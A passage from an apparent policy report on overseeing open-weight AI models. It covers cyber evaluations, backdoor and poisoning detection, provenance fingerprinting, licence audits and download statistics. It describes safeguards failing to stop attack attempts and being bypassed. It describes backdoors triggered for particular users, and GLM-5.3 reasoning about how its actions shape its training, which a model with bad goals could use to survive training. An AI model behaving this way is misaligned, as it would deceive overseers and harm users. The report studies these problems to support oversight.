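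On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes take this as evidence that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it access. A well-run company would be a harder target, because the simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

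### What the weights leave out

Tests can show what a model does without showing why. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its actions might feed into its own training. It considered, for example, that a bad action now could be rewarded and so become more likely later. They noticed this at the safety lab Apollo Research while reading transcripts of standard behavioural tests, whose scenarios did not mention training.

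In these examples the model appeared to protect goals it believed its developer wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals and act on them afterwards. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can look for this pattern in the model's written reasoning.

Finding the cause is harder because the weights contain no record of the steps in training. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, the habit grew out of the model's reasoning about how it would be graded. To test this, researchers would need checkpoints and transcripts from training. Højmark and Newman urge developers who find reasoning about grading to say so publicly.

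The sources of the training data are almost as hard to recover. Researchers can test whether a model has seen a particular text, for instance by measuring how easily it predicts each word. Zingg and colleagues report that these tests are generally weak on large base models and only marginally stronger with access to the weights. Researchers can also get models, including closed ones, to repeat memorised passages. A repeated passage is good evidence that the text was in the data, but a regulator could not use this method to rebuild the list of sources that Meta stopped publishing after Llama 1.

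A model may also contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a coding assistant could write safe code for everyone except users who mention a certain company. The developer can plant a backdoor, and so can a dishonest employee or a stranger who posts text where developers collect training data. A few poisoned documents in that data can be enough. An overseer who does not know the trigger could run thousands of tests without setting it off.

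Zingg and colleagues conclude that access to a model's training data or weights does not meaningfully help in detecting poisoned models. The data is too vast to examine closely, and the poisoned text need not contain the bad behaviour word for word. Detectors that work by questioning the model or analysing its weights have caught poisoned models in experiments, but they often miss poisoning that works without a trigger. Even an overseer who found a backdoor could not easily prove who had planted it, because the developer could say the poisoned text came from somebody else's web page.

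Zingg and colleagues reviewed existing research and ran no experiments. They rely partly on a proof that undetectable backdoors are possible in theory, which is not evidence that any popular model has one. They expect their conclusion about current methods to need revision as detectors improve. For now, a model that passes every test could still be poisoned, and publishing the data does little to change that.

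The weights also contain no record of the tests a developer ran before release. CAISI could measure GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, but it could not learn from the weights whether Zhipu had also measured them and kept the results private. This matters to investigators trying to establish what a company knew when it released a model.

### Whether more examiners make a model safer

Several independent organisations have evaluated GLM-5.3, so an overseer who distrusts Anthropic's account, for example, can compare it with the others. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September 2026, Anthropic on 29 September and Apollo on 15 October, and the press reported Irregular's results at the end of October. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October and found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report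 *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

All this scrutiny made GLM-5.3 better understood. Whether it made anybody safer depends on whether the problems examiners find get fixed, which is harder for models than for software. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, and users install the fix to protect themselves. Zingg and colleagues found that fine-tuning does not reliably remove a dangerous behaviour from a model and sometimes only hides it better. Retraining from scratch is expensive, and no established system delivers updates to copies that people have downloaded. Someone who wants a model's help with an attack has no reason to install a safer version, since the victims are other people. Even for software, the argument that outside scrutiny improves security is weaker than it sounds, since one comparison found no significant difference between open and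 closed programs in the number or severity of their flaws.

Developers could still use outside findings to improve their next model. CAISI reported in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from building exploits. In September, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own protected models. Zhipu evidently did not fix the weakness between the two releases, although the warning came late in GLM-5.3's development. Such reports probably help defenders more than developers, because defenders can patch their systems before attackers make full use of a new model.

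The cost of testing depends on the method. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at The Last Ones would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the older Opus models. A university could afford ten attempts with either open model, though it would first need experts to build a comparable network. Studying activations or fine-tuning a large model takes much more hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, so few independent researchers can study its internals.

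Examiners who wait for the weights also start too late to affect the release. CAISI spent up to 22 days on GLM-5.2 while people were already downloading it. Before Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used them afterwards, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Some governments want to review models before release for this reason. The Kimi K3 evaluation shows that such a review can happen without a legal requirement, but that it can achieve little. The two institutes had a week and limited access, but established that the safeguards did not prevent attempted attacks. Moonshot released the weights days later, according to *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026).

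## How information is lost when models are modified, and how ancestry can be recovered

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Zhipu released it. Many people will use an altered version, under another name or inside someone else's product. CAISI's findings are still a useful guide to that version, but only for someone who knows it descends from GLM-5.2.

Suppose a research group publishes a dataset of questions and answers, and a company trains a base model partly on it. A hobbyist fine-tunes the base model to write legal letters and uploads the derivative, and a start-up builds an application on it. At each handover, one party has information that the next needs and cannot easily get elsewhere.

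| Handover | What the next party needs |
|---|---|
| Dataset to base model | The dataset's name and version, its sources, its licence and its known faults |
| Base model to derivative | The base model's name and version, what went into it, its licence, and its test results, including the bad ones |
| Derivative to application | All of the above, plus the modifier's own data and methods and the results of any tests the modifier repeated |

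### Why every descendant inherits a gap

As CSET noted, people who modify a base model cannot disclose training data that its developer kept secret. The hobbyist can describe every legal letter in the fine-tuning data but not the data used to train the base model, and the start-up knows even less.

Disclosure about a base model can also inform overseers about its derivatives. If Alibaba published a full account of Qwen's training data, overseers could apply it to every derivative they could trace back to Qwen. They therefore need both disclosure by the base developer and a reliable record of which models descend from which.

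Gaps in documentation can also start partway down the chain. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family tree of one of IBM's Granite models and found 147 models in five generations. IBM documents its models unusually well, but its documents cover only the first generation. If the developer of a second-generation model does not describe the data used to fine-tune it, the history of every model descended from it has the same gap, and IBM cannot fill it.

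### The licence audit

A licence notice is one of the easiest things to pass down the chain, because it only requires copying a few lines of text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) measured how often people do it. They began with all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025, of which 29.6 per cent named a base model and 7.1 per cent named a training dataset. Some of the others had no base model to name because their developers trained them from scratch. The missing dataset names are harder to explain, since nearly every model learned from some dataset, either directly or through its parent.

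To find complete chains, Jewitt and colleagues kept the models that at least one user had liked, added their ancestors and looked up any datasets listed for them. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for applications that used the models, and analysed the code to check that each application loaded the model and did not just mention its name. This left 124,278 chains, running from 3,338 datasets through 6,664 models to 28,516 applications. Only about one in 290 of the original models was part of a complete chain.

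The first check covered chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had one of three popular permissive licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). These licences let anyone use, change and redistribute a work, as long as copies keep the licence text and the copyright notice.

| | Number checked | Includes the full licence text | Includes the text and a copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
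| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Jewitt and colleagues use the term "permissive washing" for labelling a work as free to use without including the documents that make the label legally reliable. Even among 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations, only seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice. All-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model used by 907 of the applications, lacks the licence text, so their developers could not have copied it from the model's page.

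The two sites may differ because GitHub displays a project's files, and programmers expect to find one called LICENSE among them. On Hugging Face, uploaders usually just name the licence in the model card.

In the second check, Jewitt and colleagues started from the few datasets and models that had complete documents and followed their copyright notices downstream. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of the 58 links from these datasets to models (27.59 per cent). Applications kept the model's notice in 121 of the 2,104 links from these models to applications (5.75 per cent).

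Multiplying the two rates shows how quickly losses add up:

0.2759 × 0.0575 ≈ 0.016

At those rates, a notice would survive both steps about 1.6 per cent of the time. This figure is only illustrative, because the two rates come from different sets of links, and multiplying them assumes that people who keep one notice are no more likely than anyone else to keep another. Jewitt and colleagues also measured joint survival directly. Of the 27 applications they found with complete documents for both the dataset and the model, 12 (44.44 per cent) kept both notices. This rate is presumably higher because careful developers are careful about both, but 27 applications are too few to make it dependable. They do not extend their results to the rest of Hugging Face, because people who name their datasets may differ from people who don't.

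A missing notice also matters less for oversight than for copyright compliance. Every application in the audit names its model in its code, which is how Jewitt and colleagues identified the model, and an overseer could do the same if the code is public. A developer arguably doesn't owe a notice if the application downloads the model from Hugging Face each time it runs, because the application doesn't redistribute the weights.

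### Shorter model cards and looser licences

Laufer and colleagues collected the descriptions and model cards of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared parent models with their derivatives. When both had a card, the derivative's was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, or roughly half as long. About 30 per cent of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which fine-tuning software inserts when it writes the card.

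A modified model's card can be shorter than the original's without being worse. Someone who only compresses a model has little to add and can link to the original card, which is probably better than copying text that then goes out of date. But the link helps only if it leads to the right parent model and that model's page stays online. An automatically generated card may list the training settings accurately but omit what the modifier wanted the model to do.

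Licences can also change when a model is modified. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models in the 320,065 cases where they could, and found that 14.98 per cent, or about 48,000, differed. Most changes were towards looser terms. When derivatives of Google's Gemma models changed licence, for example, they most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't restrict use. The Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement.

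Some of these modifiers probably broke the original terms, and others may have picked the wrong label by mistake. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure to be open outweighs fear of legal action. In either case, someone who reads only the derivative's page won't learn that the base developer forbade anything.

The lists of supported languages also shrink from parent to child, often to English alone. The shorter list may describe what the modifier tested, but a fine-tuned model can probably still answer in many of its parent's languages. An overseer who relied on the list could skip the languages in which the model's refusals are weakest.

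These changes seem to result more from haste than from secrecy. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software. Nearly two-thirds of the publishers who answered the question said that time pressure often or always stopped them from documenting a model fully. Only about 13 per cent said the same of competitive concerns, which large companies give as a main reason for withholding information.

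Only 27.9 per cent of the publishers and 31.4 per cent of the users said they had been able to trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Many had trouble because the information was scattered over several sites (54.0 per cent of publishers and 42.1 per cent of users) or because the base model's creators had not documented it (40.0 and 45.3 per cent). To verify a base model, most relied on the hub's labels, academic papers or the developer's reputation, while 24.0 per cent of publishers and 14.7 per cent of users audited the model by hand or inspected its weights.

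Fewer than one in ten of the people Ajibode and colleagues invited took part in their survey, and those who did may care more about documentation than most, so the true rates of tracing could be even lower. Most respondents said that when they learn a parent model has a security flaw or a bias, they test their own model's behaviour and do not systematically work out which of their models descend from the faulty one. A test may find the fault, but it can easily miss one that, like a backdoor, appears only in unusual circumstances.

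### Inferring a parent from the weights

A model's weights are evidence of its ancestry, even if nobody kept a record. Training from scratch normally starts with random weights, so two independently trained models end up with very different weights even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning starts with the parent's weights and usually changes each one only slightly, so each weight in the derivative stays close to the corresponding weight in the parent.

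Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a free tool, released in July 2026, that uses this resemblance. It works in four steps.

The tool first samples the model's weights, which are arranged in tables called tensors. Each tensor has a role in a particular layer, and the tool uses the role and the layer number to choose 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large tensor. Because the choice doesn't depend on the values of the weights, the tool samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For a model with seven billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. This takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection and needs no special hardware.

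The tool then computes a fingerprint with four parts. The first records how widely the weights vary in each layer. The second summarises some small tensors that the tool can read in full. The third is the sample itself. The fourth is a set of singular values, which describe how strongly a tensor stretches its input in different directions.

In the third step, the tool compares the fingerprint with those of 37 known base models. For the sampled weights it uses cosine similarity. If x and y are the lists of sampled weights from the two models, their similarity is

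cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σ xᵢ² × √Σ yᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the two lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.998 when they compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B with the original, and 0.003 when they compared the copy with an unrelated model of the same shape.

Finally, the tool combines the four comparisons into a probability and gives a verdict, such as exact copy, fine-tune or no match. It names a parent only if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports that the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. If it can't compute a comparison, it fills in the average value for unrelated models, so that missing data cannot contribute to an accusation. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these thresholds because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed derivative.

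Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on real models whose ancestry the publishing organisations had documented. It picked the right parent for all 13 derivatives in the main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The lowest score for a true match was 0.94, and the highest for a false one was 0.66. The gap is clear, but the test was small. Even if the 107 comparisons were independent, zero errors would be consistent with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 2.8 per cent. Bin Adil and Aamir also fitted the probabilities to artificial examples, and advise readers to trust the ranking of candidates more than the exact figures.

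Merged models have several parents, and the tool can often estimate how much each one contributed. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. If y is the merged model's sample and x₁, x₂ and so on are the parents' samples, then

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the α values add up to 1

The parents of a merge usually descend from the same base model and are almost identical, which makes it hard to tell their contributions apart. The tool therefore subtracts one of the samples, preferably the shared base's, from all the others and works with the differences. For the merge Monarch-7B, whose creator had published the proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the user has to supply the list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of another model, the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to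 one of that model's grandparents, although it correctly did not classify the model as a merge.

### A spectral method

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use singular values to look for more distant relationships too. They distinguish models that share a base, models from the same series (such as smaller and larger versions of Qwen2.5) and models of independent origin.

For each large tensor W, they calculate its spectral energy from its singular values σᵢ:

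t(W) = √Σ σᵢ²

This equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a computer can find it quickly without calculating the singular values. Calculating it for every layer gives a curve that rises and falls through the model. If two models have different numbers of layers, Chen and colleagues stretch the shorter curve to match the longer one. They then measure the correlation between the curves and average the result over seven types of tensor.

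The reported test covered more than 110 pairs of models, but only 57 were real pairs. The others came from adding slight random noise to copies of the models. The method perfectly separated pairs that shared a base model from pairs that only belonged to the same series. The lowest score for a shared base was 0.997, and the highest for two models from the same series was 0.930.

The method was much less reliable at telling models from the same series apart from unrelated ones. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.850, where 0.5 would be no better than guessing, meaning a randomly chosen same-series pair outscored a randomly chosen unrelated pair 85 per cent of the time. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which different companies trained, scored 0.62, while two sizes of Llama 2 scored 0.45. The added noise hardly affected the scores of models that shared a base, but it cut the score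 for two sizes of Google's Gemma from 0.62 to 0.03. The method therefore provides good evidence that one model was made from another's weights, but weak evidence that two models came from the same laboratory.

Chen and colleagues also measure how far the directions within each tensor have rotated, which helps show how heavily someone has modified a model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on increasing portions of one dataset, and its similarity to the original fell from 0.976 with a tenth of the data to 0.889 with all of it. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.208 against its base. An overseer could use this similarity score to decide whether the parent's test results still apply or the derivative needs new tests.

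### Recognising a model by its answers

A company that builds on an open-weight model often keeps its own version private, so outsiders can query that version but can't download its weights. Researchers call this black-box access. With grey-box access, the service also returns the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, developed a method for both cases. They use the base model's weights to design prompts that make the model slightly more likely to output one randomly chosen word than another. A derivative tends to keep these biases, while an unrelated model should match them only by chance. The tester sends the prompts to the suspect model and counts the matches. They tested the method on five base models with 463 further-trained and 230 compressed derivatives, and report high detection rates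 and a false-positive rate close to zero. The derivatives they missed tended to have badly deteriorated general abilities.

This method suits open-weight models because anyone can download the base model and design the prompts. However, the tester must first suspect a particular base model.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, start with a list of candidate ancestors instead. They give the target and every candidate the same unfinished sentences and measure how often the continuations differ. If one candidate is closer to the target than chance would explain, the method moves it to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out, so it can find a parent and a grandparent in one search.

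Qiu and colleagues used 455 models with up to three billion weights each. Given 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, their method found both ancestors 96 per cent of the time and returned 2.1 names on average. They also proved that, with enough prompts and under certain statistical assumptions, the chance of missing an ancestor stays below a limit the user sets. A regulator drawing up a list of models to examine would want this guarantee. A company accused of copying would care more about the chance of an unrelated model being listed as an ancestor, which is the error Bin Adil and Aamir worry about most and which the guarantee does not cover.

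All of these models were much smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Methods based on a model's answers also depend on how a company runs its service. The company can filter requests, add hidden instructions or switch models without notice, and any of these could change the answers.

### Why a small error rate can produce thousands of false alarms

Suppose a regulator wants to find every undeclared derivative of one base model on Hugging Face, and scans 1.9 million models with a test that has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If almost all the models are unrelated to the base, the test will wrongly flag about 19,000 of them.

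Whether a 1 per cent false-positive rate is tolerable depends on how many real derivatives there are. If there are 10,000 and the test catches every one, it will also flag 18,900 of the other 1,890,000 models. Only about 35 per cent of the 28,900 flagged models would be real derivatives, so a regulator that made accusations based on the test alone would be wrong about two times in three.

False matches become more likely when each model is compared with many bases. If the 1 per cent rate applied separately to each of the 37 bases in modelDNA's collection, and the errors were independent, about 31 per cent of unrelated models would match at least one base by chance. The real figure is probably lower because errors for similar bases are likely to coincide, but a test that works well for one comparison could still be unsuitable for searching the whole hub.

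The same test is far more useful in a dispute about a single model. If other evidence already suggests a 50 per cent chance that one model descends from another, a positive result raises the probability to about 99 per cent. A regulator could therefore use a cheap test to narrow down the candidates, then look for independent evidence such as unusual answers, shared code or company records. A second test on the same weights would help less, because both tests might be wrong for the same reason.

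The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows how a single similarity score can mislead. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared how the weights of that model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B vary from layer to layer, and found a correlation of 0.927. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the unrelated pairs the group tested scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Qwen. Chen and colleagues later applied a version of the same method to 27 pairs of independently trained models, and five scored above 0.927, including Llama-2-7B and a DeepSeek model at 0.956. The two sets of scores may not be exactly comparable, but the later results make 0.927 much weaker evidence of derivation than it first appeared, although they don't show that Huawei trained its model independently.

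### What defeats these methods

Methods that compare weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The new model can pick up much of the original's behaviour without containing any of its weights.

Someone who copies a model's weights can try to disguise them by rearranging them so that they look different but produce the same answers. Some fingerprints, including those built on singular values, withstand certain changes of this kind, and modelDNA treats a mismatch between its four comparisons as a warning sign. But researchers have defeated fingerprints previously considered robust, and Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that theirs would survive a determined opponent. Enough further training can also erase a fingerprint, though at some point copying the weights no longer saves the developer much work.

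Ordinary modifications can also make a model's ancestry harder to identify. When Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on a model whose developer had added layers to its parent, the tool reported the difference in layers and found no match. It also cannot fully read some compressed formats. And a tool that covers 37 base models can identify only those, so a model with no match may still have an unlisted parent.

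For now, these methods are better at correcting careless records than at catching people who deliberately hide a model's origin. Even a correct match only identifies the parent model. The overseer can then find the parent's documentation and test results, and a company that can answer questions, but not training data that nobody has published.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 the company behind the AI coding tool Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that the model scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, against 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor's launch post did not mention that the company had built Composer 2 from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

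A developer called Fynn noticed an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in responses from Cursor's API, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported on 23 March that users had asked for an explanation and Cursor had confirmed that it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

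Moonshot said that Cursor had permission to use the model through a commercial partnership with the model-hosting company Fireworks AI, so the complaint was about disclosure. Particle.news reports that Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and said that Cursor would be clearer about the origins of its models in future.

Outsiders could identify the parent model without a fingerprint because Cursor had left the parent model's name in the responses. Without that slip, identifying it would have been much harder, because outsiders couldn't download Composer 2's weights and could only have used methods based on the model's answers. According to Robinson, Cursor also used about three times as much computing power for its own training as had gone into the base model. It is unclear whether the preferences that Hu and colleagues measure would survive that much further training.

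According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, Cursor later described in a paper how it had trained Composer 2, and it used the same recipe for Composer 2.5. It again started from Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining on a large dataset of code and then used reinforcement learning. The article lists the additional training data as undisclosed, so customers now know which model Composer 2.5 was built from but not what data Cursor added.

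The parent model's identity has since become a political matter. On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor's parent company told the committees it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Some of Cursor's customers may have had rules against using such models, but they could not have known that those rules applied to Composer 2 until Fynn noticed the identifier.

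## How far models spread and what hosting platforms can see

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts total Hugging Face downloads of Kimi K2.5, the model from which Cursor built Composer 2, at 11.7 million by 23 May 2026. If Cursor got its copy there, it may have added only one download to that total, however many people went on to use Composer 2. An automated software test could have added one every day without anyone reading the model's answers. Download counts are still the fullest public record of how far open-weight models spread, but overseers need to know how researchers produce them and what they leave out.

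### How researchers count downloads

On Hugging Face, any request for a model's files counts as a download, whether a person or a program makes it. Small models that other software loads automatically therefore reach very high totals. Hugging Face counted 1.55 billion downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps software search text, in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's own August report. That is about 7.3 million a day on a site that had roughly 13 million users in 2025, so programs must have made most of the requests.

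Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to remove this noise. Several of them work at Hugging Face, so they could use its internal records of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, because these probably had few users besides their developers. This left 851,000 of the 1.88 million public models, with 2.2 billion downloads in total. The dropped models accounted for only 2.4 per cent of all downloads.

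Under this rule, a program that fetches the same model every morning still adds 365 downloads a year. For example, vLLM, a popular tool for running models, automatically downloads an old model, OPT-125M, when its programmers test new code, although hardly anyone uses it any more. Longpre and colleagues therefore based many of their results only on downloads within a year of a model's creation. They reason that a better model has usually appeared by then, and that most later downloads are automatic.

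The one-year rule also excludes real use. Thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face date from 2022, according to The AI Wire, and some companies presumably still rely on them. Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they collected the data, so a model that was deleted after thousands of downloads isn't in their figures, even though copies may still be in use.

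When someone downloads a compressed copy of a Qwen model from a hobbyist's page, researchers also have to decide whether to credit the download to the hobbyist or to Qwen's developer. Longpre and colleagues credited the uploader in some of their results, and in others they traced the model back through its parent models and credited the developer of the base model. Overseers can use the results by base developer to see whose training data and safeguards people are relying on, and the results by uploader to see who published the file and could correct its documentation or take it down.

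### Where the models come from

The shares below credit the uploader and count only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

| Uploader | June 2020 to August 2025 | Models created in the last year of that period |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals with no affiliation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
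| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |

In the last year of the data, China overtook the United States in downloads for the first time. But 57.6 per cent of that year's downloads were of models from individuals or from groups with no national base. Longpre and colleagues looked up the countries of organisations but not of individuals, to protect individuals' privacy. A regulator that sorted models by the uploader's country could not assign a country to more than half of the downloads.

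Other researchers give China a much larger share. In its spring review, Hugging Face (2026) put Chinese models at 41 per cent of the past year's downloads, without explaining how it credited copies. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 mainstream language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion (56 per cent), American models for 723 million and European models for 163 million. Lambert and Brand left out image generators and search models, and their list consists mainly of well-known developers' own releases. This excludes most of the hobbyists and online groups that make up the majority in the table above, so the shares of 17 per cent and 56 per cent can both be right.

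Counts of derivatives vary just as widely. In its August report, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google, according to Constellation Research. Fortune (2026) reported that in the same month Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 for Qwen. Different counting rules can produce such a gap. In its spring review, Hugging Face counted about 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but more than 200,000 models when it included all those with Qwen in their tags.

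### The companies and volunteers in between

Many of the downloads not attributed to any country are of versions posted by accounts that repackage other people's models to run on particular hardware or software. In the year to August 2025, an account serving users of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, received 16.4 per cent of downloads of new models, compared with 14.2 per cent for DeepSeek and Qwen combined. Longpre and colleagues put the combined share of the LM Studio account and two similar ones, comfy and mlx-community, at over 22 per cent.

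These accounts have become important to overseers because the base developer controls few of the files that people run at home. Hugging Face hosts 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, and Qwen published only 54 of them, according to The AI Wire. If Alibaba, Qwen's developer, found a dangerous fault in a model and added a warning to its own page, someone who downloaded one of the other 28,477 versions might never see it.

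Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares sᵢ:

H = Σ sᵢ²

The Herfindahl index (H) measures market concentration by adding up the squares of all the firms' market shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market with many small firms. In the year to August 2025, the ten most popular uploaders had 53.4 per cent of the downloads of new models, and the squares of their shares add up to 0.046. No other uploader had more than 2.2 per cent, so the rest can add at most 0.010, and H must be about 0.05. A market divided equally among 20 uploaders would have about the same H.

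Before late 2022, the market was much easier to monitor because Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for between 40 and 60 per cent of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that concentration fell sharply when hobbyists began adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion and started to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen gained users.

### Why fewer downloads go to models with disclosed data

Longpre and colleagues hired trained annotators to read the documentation of 2,875 heavily downloaded models. In 2022, 79.3 per cent of downloads went to models whose developers named their training data and used publicly available data. By 2025 that share had fallen to 39 per cent, while the share going to models with no information about their training data had risen from 9.8 to 43.1 per cent.

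Part of this fall may have occurred because the annotators judged derivatives only by the data that the modifier had added. They were told to label a derivative "not disclosed" if its page mentioned no additional data, even if the parent's data was public. A compressed copy often has no new data to mention. But compressed models grew from almost none of the downloads to 12.2 per cent over the same period, so they could explain only about 12 points of the 40-point fall, even if all of them had fully documented parents.

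A change in what people download probably explains more of the drop. Models that classify or index text, such as Google's BERT, whose training data is public, received about three-quarters of downloads before late 2022 but only 22.9 per cent in 2025. Even if developers' disclosure habits had not changed, the average would have dropped as people moved from BERT to chatbots and image generators.

Even so, Islam and Zaman found that scores also tended to fall within model families, so the changing mix doesn't fully explain the decline. The cause also makes little difference to an overseer. People increasingly download models that can write code and produce realistic images, and the overseer usually can't find out what data these models were trained on.

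### The coverage problem

The 2,875 models the annotators examined make up 0.15 per cent of the public models on Hugging Face but account for 49.6 per cent of downloads. The remaining downloads are spread thinly across the other 99.85 per cent of models.

| Group | Models | Share of downloads | Average downloads per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily downloaded sample | 2,875 | 49.6% | About 380,000 |
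| Others with at least 200 downloads | About 848,000 | 48.0% | About 1,250 |
| Fewer than 200 downloads | About 1.03 million | 2.4% | About 50 |

To raise coverage from half of downloads to 97.6 per cent, an overseer who had already examined the sample would have to examine another 848,000 models, almost 300 times as many. If an automatic test took one hour per model, a single machine would finish the sample in four months but need another 97 years for the additional models. A regulator could rent more machines and use fingerprints of the weights to avoid testing near-identical copies more than once. But it could not read all 848,000 model cards or write to every uploader.

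Hugging Face's spring review understates how many models an overseer would need to track. It attributes the 49.6 per cent of downloads to the 200 most-downloaded models, or 0.01 per cent of the total, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats the claim. Longpre and colleagues took the top 200 for each of 265 weeks, and those weekly lists contain 2,875 different models. An overseer who planned for only 200 models would cover less than half of downloads. Predicting which of this week's uploads will be on such a list is also harder than drawing it up afterwards.

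The most recent figures seem to show much stronger concentration. Hugging Face had 2.96 million public models by August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, and 1.5 per cent of them took 99.2 per cent of all downloads, as theCUBE Research also noted. But 1.5 per cent is still about 44,000 models, and the raw download counts include billions of automatic requests for a few older, popular models. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that one model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 9.1 per cent of all downloads among the top 3,000 models in a July 2026 snapshot.

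The download figures support CSET's case for concentrating on a few rich developers, but only for some dangers. By 2025, more than half of recent downloads went to models from developers outside the top 20, up from about 20 per cent a few years earlier, even though Longpre and colleagues credited derivatives to the developers of their base models. An overseer who watched only the top 20 would have had no contact with the developers behind most downloads.

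However, most downloads are of models too weak to worry a cyber-security agency. According to The AI Wire, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1 per cent. The open models that worried AISI and CAISI were far larger than most of the models people download, and only a handful of companies train models that large. DeepSeek alone had 47 per cent of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked for models with at least 250 billion weights. An overseer that mainly fears automated hacking can therefore learn most of what it needs to know about the base models from a few developers and its own tests.

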